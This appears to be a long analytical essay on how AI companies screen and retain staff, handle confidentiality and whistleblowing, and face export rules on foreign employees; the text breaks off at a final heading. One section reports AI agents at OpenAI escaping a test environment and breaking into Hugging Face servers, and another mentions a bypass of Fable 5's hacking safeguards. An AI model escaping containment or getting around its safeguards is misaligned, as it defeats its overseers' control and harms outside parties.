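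Every applicant to Anthropic has a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that an interviewer asked one applicant how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Other applicants remember a milder question about safety costing the company revenue, perhaps because interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a fixed script. Interviewers also ask about a moral quandary the applicant has faced.

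Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, calls the mission "the final arbiter in our decisions". *Talent culture strategy at Anthropic*, an article by the recruitment software company MokaHR, describes commitment to the mission as a "structural gate", which suggests that talent can't make up for a poor answer about it. Anthropic is less strict about background, and about half of its technical staff had no earlier experience of machine learning. It also wants people with little ego, a trait that Boris Cherny, who created its coding tool Claude Code, looks for in new hires (Fortune, 2026). Screening for low ego guards more against mistakes than betrayal, since people who can admit they are wrong are easier to correct.

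The interview hasn't ended doubts about new hires' motives, even inside Anthropic. According to a source who spoke to Axios, chief executive Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

OpenAI seems to treat commitment as one quality among several. Its *Interview guide* lists "alignment with our mission and values" after collaboration, communication and openness to feedback. Applicants discuss their motives in an early call, then take skills tests and spend four to six hours in final interviews about their area of expertise. The guide mentions no separate values round, but recruiters expect a thoughtful answer to "Why OpenAI?", according to advice OpenAI published in 2025.

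### Watching people for longer

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, made its own screening harder in 2018 when it decided to keep most new research private by default. MIRI explained in its *2018 update* (2018) that staff could think more freely if they didn't have to worry whether each new idea might also help someone build dangerous AI. But MIRI expected more trouble attracting and judging researchers, because it would share less work and so have fewer chances to try people out.

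MIRI tried to make up for this by spending time with possible recruits. With a partner organisation, it ran workshops of four and a half days on AI risk for computer scientists who were probably good enough to hire. That summer it also took six interns and 30 fellows. It wanted people who took the alignment problem seriously and could program like a strong Google engineer, but it didn't require a PhD or any research experience. In *2018 in review* (2019), it counted three new research staff since its fundraiser of late 2017 and thought six to eight hires by the end of 2019 most likely. That was slow, though nobody can tell how many people it would have hired with an open research programme.

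Smaller non-profits use shorter trials. Michelle Hutchinson, who has hired for effective altruist organisations for over ten years, describes her methods in *Some surprising hiring practices I follow* (2025). Applicants for advising roles at 80,000 Hours take a work test of about two hours, most of it a call with a staff member about people they might advise. This tests their judgement directly, instead of relying on what they say about it when asked about their values.

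Hutchinson also likes informal references, ideally from someone who has worked with both her and the applicant, because she then knows how generous that person's praise usually is. One commenter now refuses most such requests. Applicants may not know that anyone is asking about them, and their current manager could find out that they are looking for another job. Former colleagues may also have signed agreements not to criticise each other, and be unable to explain why they won't comment.

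### Low pay as a signal

Employers can screen applicants for commitment to AI safety by offering low pay. Anyone can say they care about safety, but few people will give up $200,000 a year for it, so applicants who only want money will usually turn the job down. This approach is based on the economic theory that committed staff accept lower pay, and it also saves the employer money.

In 2018, MIRI said that it could usually pay what people with the right skills needed, but warned that the job was "a pretty terrible deal if all you wanted was a job". A blunt warning has an advantage over an interview because applicants who lose interest withdraw on their own and have no interviewer to deceive. In *Job-Fit Measures*, the US Office of Personnel Management recommends giving fit questionnaires early for much the same reason, though it says research on using them to reject people is still at an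 early stage.

Low pay is a poor way to screen applicants for a sensitive project, because a spy with a second income from a foreign government would still take the job. It also deters committed people with debts or children, and those who do accept may be easier to bribe. Leading AI companies can't use it anyway, because they offer high salaries and shares to compete for engineers. Anthropic offers to match shares that employees donate, up to a quarter of their grant. Giving away shares is a costly signal of a sort, but it comes after the person has been hired and shows generosity more than discretion.

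### The argument over "value alignment"

Many AI safety non-profits grew out of the effective altruism (EA) movement, whose members call sharing an organisation's goals "value alignment". EA members have argued for years about how much value alignment should matter relative to skill.

The strongest argument for screening applicants for commitment applies to work that is hard to measure. A company that wants profit can see roughly how much each salesperson brings in and pay accordingly. A research group trying to reduce the risk from AI may not know for years whether its work helped, so it has to rely more on staff wanting the right thing. *Organizational alignment*, a forum post for growing EA organisations, makes this argument and adds that alignment matters more for people with more power. For other roles, its author mostly hired whoever was most competent, and thought that hiring only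 effective altruists would have been "fatally limiting". The author credits much of the thinking to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose crypto exchange FTX later collapsed in a fraud, so the post is not clear evidence that the approach works.

Another reason to screen for commitment is that some work is hard to supervise closely. *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (2026), from the training organisations Kairos and Constellation, separates "hard ops" such as finance and law, which an experienced outsider can do, from "soft ops" such as running a research programme. The post argues that soft ops takes commitment and a good knowledge of the field, because staff have to spot opportunities that nobody has told them to look for. Some organisations also fear that, although one outsider changes little, ten who later hire others may change the organisation's purpose. Promotion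 adds to this worry, because a specialist who starts with no say over strategy may be running a department five years later.

People who would put skill first reply that the filter excludes too many candidates. Kairos and Constellation report that non-research jobs often attract hundreds of applicants, of whom between none and five are committed, knowledgeable about AI safety and generally competent. They were launching a programme to train such people, so they had a reason to stress the shortage, but other posts agree. Nesic Skuratova (2024) argues in *Hiring non-EA talent* that asking applicants to show commitment to EA shrinks a pool that is already too small. *Hiring*, a post of lessons from recruitment, warns that even a slight preference for EA leaves so few candidates that wrongly rejecting a good one does unusual harm.

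Experienced managers are especially scarce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations have published about hiring, finds that the market mostly offers "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors". One grantmaker quoted there usually prefers the junior, because commitment doesn't depend on experience and a young person can learn the job. The review notes that this grantmaker also started young. Some experienced people stay away. *Senior EA ops roles* describes a hiring manager who more or less said that they wouldn't want its author involved in the biggest strategic decisions, for lack of a technical background. If insiders value the skills they have and discount others, they will overrate each other.

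It also matters whether commitment can be learned. MIRI thought in 2018 that it could, saying that many people found its ideas silly at first and came to accept them after months or years of contact. *Talent, value alignment and scaling the animal movement* proposes training newcomers in the history and main ideas of animal advocacy, and teaching managers to work with people who don't yet share its values. Knowledge of a field can certainly be taught, and interviewers can easily mistake a lack of it for a lack of concern. A security engineer who has never heard the usual arguments about AI risk might find them convincing within a month. But an employer can't count on that, and the engineer may have access to the model weights by then.

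There is little evidence on who is right. In a discussion of *EA organizations often underrate experience relative to "intelligence" and "value alignment"*, a commenter named Ben described a spreadsheet he made of every major problem he knew of at EV (Effective Ventures, a group of EA charities). He had hoped to prove that outside experts helped, but found that they did worse than insiders about as often as they did better. A colleague who tried the same exercise also got mixed results. Neither published their list, and another commenter pointed out that experts who arrive after a crisis has begun may do badly for reasons unrelated to their skill.

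The rule in *Organizational alignment* seems sensible for most jobs, but it gives no clear answer for the engineer who guards the model weights. That job carries a lot of power, and its results are hard to judge, since a year without a theft may mean that security was good or that nobody tried to steal the weights. Both facts favour hiring for commitment, but the risk that a single wrong setting could expose the weights favours hiring for skill.

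### What a good fit predicts

Person–organisation fit is psychologists' term for the match between a person's values and an employer's. Arthur, Bell and colleagues (2006) pooled earlier studies in a meta-analysis, *The Use of Person–Organization Fit in Employment Decision Making*. They found that fit had a correlation of 0.15 with job performance, 0.24 with staying in the job and 0.31 with attitudes such as job satisfaction.

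A correlation of 0.15 is very weak. If an employer ranked applicants by fit and hired from the top half, about 55% of those hired would perform better than the average applicant, compared with 50% if it hired at random. The result for turnover is more useful. In a company that loses a fifth of its staff each year, roughly 25% of people in the lower half for fit would leave, compared with 15% of those in the upper half. Lower turnover has some security value because people who leave take what they know with them. But the effects vary between workplaces, and the likely range for both performance and turnover included zero, so in some workplaces a fit score may predict nothing.

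Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson (2005), in *Consequences of Individuals' Fit at Work*, pooled 172 studies and were more positive about fit in general. Person–job fit, which includes whether someone has the skills the job needs, had a correlation of 0.20 with overall performance, compared with 0.07 for fit with the organisation. Fit with the organisation correlated much more strongly, at 0.51, with how attached people felt to their employer, but loyalty to an employer can conflict with loyalty to the project's purpose.

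Screening for fit also carries legal risk in the United States. Arthur and colleagues point out that a fit interview used to decide who gets a job is legally an employment test. If it disproportionately excludes a protected group, the employer may have to show that it predicts performance or turnover. Evidence that employees who fit well enjoy their work more would probably not be enough.

### Can a test detect dishonesty?

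Integrity tests come closer to measuring trustworthiness. Applicants answer questions about past misconduct and their attitudes to theft and rule-breaking, or about related personality traits. Van Iddekinge and colleagues pooled 104 studies in 2012 and found a correlation of 0.15 with job performance and 0.32 with bad behaviour at work. The correlation with bad behaviour was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, but only 0.15 when researchers used employers' records. The higher figure may partly measure candour, because people who admit to bad attitudes on a test also admit to bad behaviour in a survey. Studies by companies that sell the tests also found a stronger correlation with job performance than independent studies did, 0.27 against 0.12.

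Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt replied that integrity tests predict both performance and misconduct well. Their 1993 meta-analysis used a much larger collection of results and estimated the correlation with performance at 0.41. Much of that collection came from test publishers, who hold the most data but also have the most to gain from favorable results.

Serious betrayal is rare, so even if the tests work, most of the applicants they reject would not have committed it. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants would go on to do great harm, and a test has a correlation of 0.15 with doing so. An employer that rejected the 200 lowest scorers would remove about three of the ten, along with 197 people who would not have done such harm. And no one knows whether a test that picks out people who steal warehouse stock would also pick out someone willing to sell model weights.

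### Better ways to test skill

Employers only learn how well the people they hire perform, never the people they turn away. Researchers adjust for this by raising the correlations they observe. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that earlier reviews had raised them too far. Some psychologists think the new figures are now too low, but the ranking is instructive. The table adds Arthur's result for fit, and its last column assumes that scores and performance follow bell curves:

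| Method | Correlation with job performance | Top-half scorers who become top-half performers |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Work sample test | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.31 | 60% |
| Integrity test | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |
| Person–organisation fit | 0.15 | 55% |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 52% |

In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every applicant the same planned questions and scores the answers against a guide. Hutchinson prefers unstructured interviews because she can follow up on what interests her about each person. The figures support structured interviews, however, and a commenter who found them boring had still made nearly all their best hires by following a well-designed process. Anthropic's culture interview, which has suggested questions, is probably in between, and writing a scoring guide for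 it would take little effort.

The table offers only weak support for either side of the forum debate. Fit predicts little, and years of experience predict even less, so an employer that wants skill should set a work test rather than simply hire the most experienced applicant.

### Rehearsed answers

Applicants have much more reason to lie about their values than employees who fill in a questionnaire for researchers. According to Axios, some people applying to Anthropic pay thousands of dollars for coaching, and the founder of one coaching company thinks this is worthwhile if it raises a salary by $200,000. Now that the share price question has appeared in the press, anyone can prepare for it.

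Rehearsal could make a culture interview much less useful. Suppose 30 of 100 applicants are committed to the mission, and 80% of them pass the interview, along with 30% of the others. Of the 45 who pass, 24 are committed, or 53%. If rehearsal doubles the pass rate among the uncommitted to 60%, 66 people pass and only 36% of them are committed, slightly more than the 30% the company would get with no interview.

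The question can also penalise honesty. One applicant wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, that they had told the interviewer they would not be happy if the shares went to zero, and the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. Most people would be unhappy to lose a fortune, including many who would accept the loss for the sake of safety. An interviewer who marks down this answer may select people who will say what the company wants to hear. The question about a moral quandary is better in this respect because it concerns something that happened, and the interviewer can ask a referee who was there.

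### How referrals narrow a team

A recommendation from a trusted colleague is harder to fake than an interview answer, and Los Alamos relied on this when it let colleagues vouch for scientists who couldn't get clearance. But people mostly know others like themselves. Suppose half of an organisation's staff belong to one community. Members recommend other members nine times in ten, and the rest of the staff recommend members three times in ten. If the organisation hires only by referral, 60% of the next recruits will be members, and the share among new recruits will eventually settle at 75%, even though nobody meant to exclude anyone.

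Arthur and colleagues describe a theory in which people apply to organisations that share their values, those organisations choose people who resemble existing staff, and those who don't fit leave. A values interview strengthens the tendency to choose similar people. References from a small circle also tend to repeat each other. If five friends all trust an applicant because a sixth does, their references amount to one opinion, and they are all wrong if the sixth is.

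### Anthropic's retention rate

The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that Anthropic's two-year retention was 80%, compared with 78% for Google DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta. MokaHR also puts Anthropic's rate at about 80%, without a date. IGotAnOffer's *How to get a job at Anthropic* lists an article by one of Anthropic's recruiting heads about how the company kept 80% of its talent. Comparable figures for late 2026 are hard to find.

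The culture interview may not explain Anthropic's 80% retention rate, since DeepMind's was almost as high and money is an obvious alternative explanation. If an engineer receives $1 million of shares over four years and their value rises tenfold, leaving after two years means giving up $5 million. In August 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic had not yet gone public, so staff with shares had a reason to wait for the listing. The 80% figure also covers people who joined at least two years earlier, when the company was much smaller, and they may differ from the newer staff whose motives Amodei has questioned.

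Staying at a company is a poor measure of trustworthiness. A spy has good reason to stay, and a committed safety researcher may resign because the company has started to cut corners.

To find out whether its interview works, a company would have to compare people who did well in it with people who did badly. One of Hutchinson's commenters suggested letting a few rejected candidates, chosen at random, go on to the next round. A large AI company could go further and hire some of them for jobs with no access to anything sensitive. It would need about 350 hires with recorded interview scores to have a good chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.15. Anthropic and OpenAI recruit enough people to do that, but a non-profit with 20 staff will never hire that many.

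## When commitment to safety conflicts with confidentiality

An AI company that hires people for their commitment to safety may find that they put safety ahead of protecting the company's secrets. A confidentiality agreement usually forbids them to warn anyone outside the company, and it can keep a failed test secret as well as a valuable training method. OpenAI and members of its safety staff have disagreed about this since 2024, and three people lost their jobs in the latest dispute, in the autumn of 2026.

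### The October 2026 dismissals

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. OpenAI said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and that it had found a pattern of misconduct (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Journal alleged that the three had given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026).

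Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) later reported that OpenAI suspected a leak of model designs to an outside expert over the messaging app Signal. At the time, the expert worked for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. The press has reported little evidence beyond the disappearing-messages setting on the researchers' phones, which careful people with nothing to hide might use as well as people hiding a leak.

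Two of the three had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently. The researchers' explanations come from their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and from Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*:

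- The technical contact for METR says that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- A second researcher was working with other AI companies on commitments to keep advanced models easy to monitor. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed.
- The third says OpenAI told her it was because she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

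OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI has given no details of the violations, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone shared a secret, how much harm that could have done, or how clear the rules were. The researchers wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. If so, an honest employee could have broken a rule without knowing it.

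Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October about the dismissal of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any. The word "whistleblowers" doesn't quite fit either side's account. OpenAI says that the three broke the rules. The three say that they stayed within the rules, and they don't claim to have broken confidentiality to warn the public.

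### Aschenbrenner's memo and OpenAI's exit agreements

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives Aschenbrenner's account. Aschenbrenner wrote a memo criticising the company's security and sent it to the board after a serious security incident. OpenAI reprimanded him and later dismissed him for leaking. He says that the document he was accused of leaking contained nothing confidential, that sharing it was normal practice, and that OpenAI told him he would have kept his job if he hadn't sent the memo.

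OpenAI told reporters that the security concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal, and it disputed his description of its security. Both sides agree that he shared an internal document with outsiders, but they disagree about whether it was sensitive and whether sharing it was the real reason he was dismissed. The case at least shows that someone who worries a great deal about foreign spies can still have a looser idea of confidentiality than their employer.

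A month later the press revealed that the exit agreement OpenAI gave people who resigned included a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and that those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring, refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts his shares at nearly $2 million, and *OpenAI Exodus* gives them as 85% of his family's net worth. Chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

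A promise not to disparage is different from a duty of confidentiality. Kokotajlo still had to keep OpenAI's secrets after he refused to sign. Signing would also have stopped him from criticising the company, even on the basis of public information. Such clauses protect a company's reputation but not its model weights, so a project can drop them without making theft easier. OpenAI removed them from future contracts and released most former employees from them, and Anthropic dropped its own non-disparagement terms, according to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers.

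In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes their claim that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The signatories asked companies to allow criticism about risks and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked them not to punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. They accepted that once a good anonymous channel exists, employees should try it first.

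A month after the letter, OpenAI whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, that they had filed a complaint calling the company's severance and confidentiality agreements illegally restrictive. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024) describes the complaint and a letter about it from Senator Chuck Grassley.

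### Why each employee can't decide what to disclose

The risk that someone will disclose a secret through honest misjudgement grows with the number of people who know it, as the risk of theft does. Suppose 200 employees know about a method that would do harm if it became public, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that the public ought to know. If they decide independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them publishes it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and it can happen even when nobody is malicious or unusually careless.

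Compartmentation makes these judgements harder. A tester who sees a model fail may not know that another team has already fixed the fault, or that managers have postponed the release. The person who receives a warning may also have weak security. Model designs sent in a private chat are stored on personal phones, outside the company's defences, where an intelligence service could steal them even if both people in the chat are trustworthy.

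Unauthorised disclosures can also harm the people who work on safety. A company that can't rely on its staff to follow the rules may give outside evaluators less access. The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case to end or narrow its work with METR.

### Why screening for obedience removes a safeguard

Often only an AI company's staff can see the dangers there. The "Right to Warn" letter said that as long as governments lack effective oversight of AI companies, current and former employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable ..." (quoted in Whistleblowers Blog's *Open letter from OpenAI employees highlights concerns around oversight and whistleblower protections*).

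The Hugging Face incident supports their argument. According to the House Democrats, who cite The New York Times, two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that models could ship on time. OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Congress did not mention those warnings. OpenAI later said that when it ran its new monitors on a replay of the incident, they flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. The employees' concern therefore looks well founded, although a replay is an easier test than a live incident.

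Nolan (2026) argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This slightly overstates their control, since METR published a detailed report on Hugging Face and California requires developers to notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. But METR investigated because OpenAI invited it, and a developer can report only the incidents it recognises.

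Hiring people who never question an instruction would reduce leaks, but also warnings. Suppose ten employees know about a real danger and each has an independent 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 89%. If screening for obedience halves each person's chance to 10%, the chance of any report falls to 65%. If only three people know, it falls from 49% to 27%. Compartmentation therefore limits warnings as well as leaks, and screening for obedience reduces the chance of a report by a larger proportion when fewer people know about the danger.

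When many people know something, both a mistaken disclosure and a justified warning become likely. The harm from a mistaken disclosure depends on who receives it. Mistakenly reporting a danger to a regulator who must keep the information secret takes up some of officials' time, whereas nobody can take back what an employee posts online. It therefore makes sense to let staff report freely to a few trusted recipients and to be much stricter about publication, provided that at least one recipient is independent of the company.

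### What California's SB 53 protects

California has roughly adopted that compromise. SB 53, a state law in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced AI models to punish certain employees for reporting a danger, or to use contracts that prevent such reports. The protection has three main conditions:

- The person must be an employee whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
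- They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Broadly, that means a risk that an AI model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- They must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

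Imagine a tester at a large AI company who finds that a new model gives beginners expert help in making a lethal virus. Managers release the model anyway and state publicly that tests found no serious danger. The protection then depends on who reports what, and to whom:

| Report | Protected? |
|---|---|
| The tester tells a manager, or sends the results to the attorney general | Yes, under SB 53 |
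| The tester sends the same results to a journalist or a safety non-profit | No |
| A contractor on the testing team sends them to the attorney general | Not under SB 53, which covers only employees |
| An engineer who works on billing tells the attorney general that the public statement was false | Probably, under an older law |
| The tester reports a different fault, which could cause $100 million of damage but no injuries | Not under SB 53, unless the company has also broken that law |

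The tester's report is protected as long as the tester's belief was reasonable, even if experts later find that the model's instructions would not have worked. The billing engineer's case depends on California's general whistleblower law, which covers all employees who report suspected law-breaking to the government or to a manager. SB 53 makes it illegal for a developer to publish materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the engineer would be reporting suspected law-breaking as well as a danger.

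Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed whom SB 53 covers. That is a weakness, because an engineer who builds training software may notice a danger before anyone on the safety team does. But the limit on who may receive a report seems sensible for technical secrets, because a journalist rarely needs a recipe for a virus to report that a company ignored a failed test.

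Under SB 53, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Even a contribution can be difficult to show, since managers seldom write down such a motive. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections.

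SB 53 would probably not have protected the three researchers if they had sent secret model designs to someone at Redwood Research, even with good motives. It also does not specifically protect conversations with METR, a private organisation, so the researchers needed OpenAI's permission for those. It could protect them if they were dismissed partly for warning their own managers about a catastrophic danger.

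### The federal bill and the companies' own channels

Federal law has no equivalent for AI staff in general. Employees of companies listed on a US stock exchange, which now include Anthropic, can report suspected fraud against shareholders, so a false statement to investors about safety tests might qualify. A danger that involves neither illegal conduct nor misleading investors usually doesn't qualify.

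The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would fill much of this gap. It would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. It would also protect reports of security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, a description that fits Aschenbrenner's memo well. Reports to managers, federal agencies and Congress would all be protected, but employees would not gain a general right to take secrets to the press. Congress had not passed the bill by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged lawmakers to expand the current proposals.

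Public pressure may still influence lawmakers. In September 2026, members of Congress called for new AI rules after an Anthropic researcher spoke publicly about AI escaping human control, according to Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026). An employee can often describe this kind of fear without revealing how any model works.

SB 53 requires large developers to provide an internal channel for reporting dangers anonymously and to send monthly updates to the person who made the report. OpenAI also has a Raising Concerns Policy, which AIWI says prohibits retaliation. These channels are quick and keep technical secrets inside the company, but the people who receive a warning may be the ones whose launch it would delay. Before the Hugging Face incident, employees' warnings about monitoring reached executives, who put the schedule first.

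Outside evaluators who work inside a company could help reconcile safety with confidentiality, because staff could show them confidential evidence without breaking any rule. In their letter, the dismissed researchers noted that Altman had publicly promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with these evaluators. Without written limits, employees may tell evaluators too little or too much, depending on how cautious they are.

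### Does monitoring discourage legitimate reports?

Nobody seems to have directly measured whether insider-risk monitoring makes AI staff less willing to report dangers. The three researchers wrote that their dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". They knew many of those colleagues, but they were also criticising the company that had just dismissed them. Even if they are right, the fear may come from the dismissals and the unclear rules more than from the monitoring.

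Monitoring for leaks can easily pick up safety complaints too, as it did at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Some FDA scientists had complained that the agency was approving unsafe medical devices. The agency suspected them of leaking manufacturers' confidential information and installed monitoring software on their work computers. The software also captured their messages to members of Congress, lawyers and journalists. In 2012 the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers, warned agencies that monitoring could count as retaliation if it deliberately targeted employees' submissions to the Office. The scientists had complained before the monitoring began, so the case doesn't show how many others stayed silent.

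AI companies could learn more from their own reporting channels, though the number of reports is hard to interpret. If it fell after October 2026, staff might be afraid to report problems, or the company might have fixed some of them. Anonymous surveys would help, especially if they included a question about whether staff had seen a danger and not reported it. A company could also compare teams that it began to monitor at different times.

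Monitoring is most likely to discourage anonymous reports, because access logs can reveal who made them. If an anonymous report quotes a failed test and only three people opened the results that week, a manager with access to the logs can narrow the source to those three people. The company needs the logs to catch thieves, but it could bar managers from searching them to identify someone who has made a report, and require someone outside the management chain to approve any search needed to investigate a suspected leak.

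## The cost of excluding people by nationality, affiliation or politics

An employer can lower the risk of betrayal more quickly by excluding a whole group, such as citizens of a rival country or former staff of a distrusted company, than by monitoring what employees do. A group ban requires no investigators or long waits. But it takes no account of skill, and most of the people it excludes would never have done any harm.

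### When a conversation in California counts as an export

US export law covers some kinds of knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, or talks to them about the technology, the law treats this as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) calls this a "deemed export". A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident (green-card holder) or a protected refugee or asylee. The employer needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology to that person's country.

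The rule can treat very similar people differently, such as three engineers who grew up in Shanghai and whose parents still live there. The first is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, so showing them a controlled chip design is an export to China and probably needs a licence. The second became a Canadian citizen before moving to California, so showing them the same design is an export to Canada. The third has a green card, so the rule doesn't apply. A foreign intelligence service could put pressure on any of their parents.

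Each licence application covers one person and includes a CV with every gap explained, a record of any military service and an account of what the person will work on. The Bureau of Industry and Security aims to approve applications unless it sees an unacceptable risk that the technology will reach unauthorised users. Until it decides, the company has to keep the employee away from the controlled work. Just Security points out that existing exceptions spare nationals of some partner countries this process, but not nationals of China, the largest source of elite AI researchers trained abroad. Under the separate rules on arms exports, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

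Until 2026 these rules affected only some AI work, because the government had never treated an AI model as controlled technology. Testers were the most likely to be affected. A test of whether a model can help someone build a chemical weapon may show the tester controlled information, even if the model is not controlled.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers because it had no quick way to sort them by nationality.

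By Anthropic's account, the government's stated worry was that someone had found a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with hacking. That had little to do with foreign staff, since such a trick works as well for an American as for a foreigner. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had turned up only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. But the Commerce Department used export law, which distinguishes people by nationality, and so excluded some of the people who build and test the models.

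The department had often sent private letters of this type to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) raises a further doubt, because the government had advised in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to change that. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

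On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, but not Fable 5. Four days later the department dropped the licence requirement for both models. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic promised in return to search for security problems itself, tell officials about malicious use and help write standards for later models. None of those commitments concerned its employees' nationality.

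Anthropic has not published an estimate of the work it lost in those two to three weeks, but a permanent rule would cause far greater losses. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* argued that if the government applied the same restriction to every company, developing the most advanced models would become unprofitable and possibly illegal, because so many foreigners work on them. That may overstate the effect, since companies could apply for licences, but applying separately for each employee would be slow. Before the June letter, officials had also considered barring foreign staff from the most advanced models, but they dropped the idea after companies objected, according to a report in The Information that Just Security cites.

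### How many AI researchers come from abroad

AI companies don't publish the nationalities of their staff, but two research groups have counted AI researchers more broadly. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracks AI talent, found that 38% of authors at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. It also found that 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions. Just Security reported both groups' figures. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team estimated in April 2026 that only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers are American.

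A nationality rule would remove fewer people than these figures suggest. Someone who studied in Beijing 15 years ago may now be a US citizen, and "born or educated abroad" also includes Americans who earned a degree in Britain. The number who are foreign persons in the legal sense is unknown.

For a new post, losing half the applicants may not matter much. If skill is normally distributed, cutting the pool from 100 to 50 lowers the expected skill of the best applicant only from about 2.5 to 2.2 standard deviations above average. A ban would hurt an existing team more. If ten of the 20 engineers who run a training system are foreign, excluding them removes ten people who know how that system fails, and their replacements may need months to learn it. Some of the ten would also go to work for competitors. China uses programmes such as Qiming to recruit researchers, including top scientists with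 no earlier ties to the country.

### What a passport predicts

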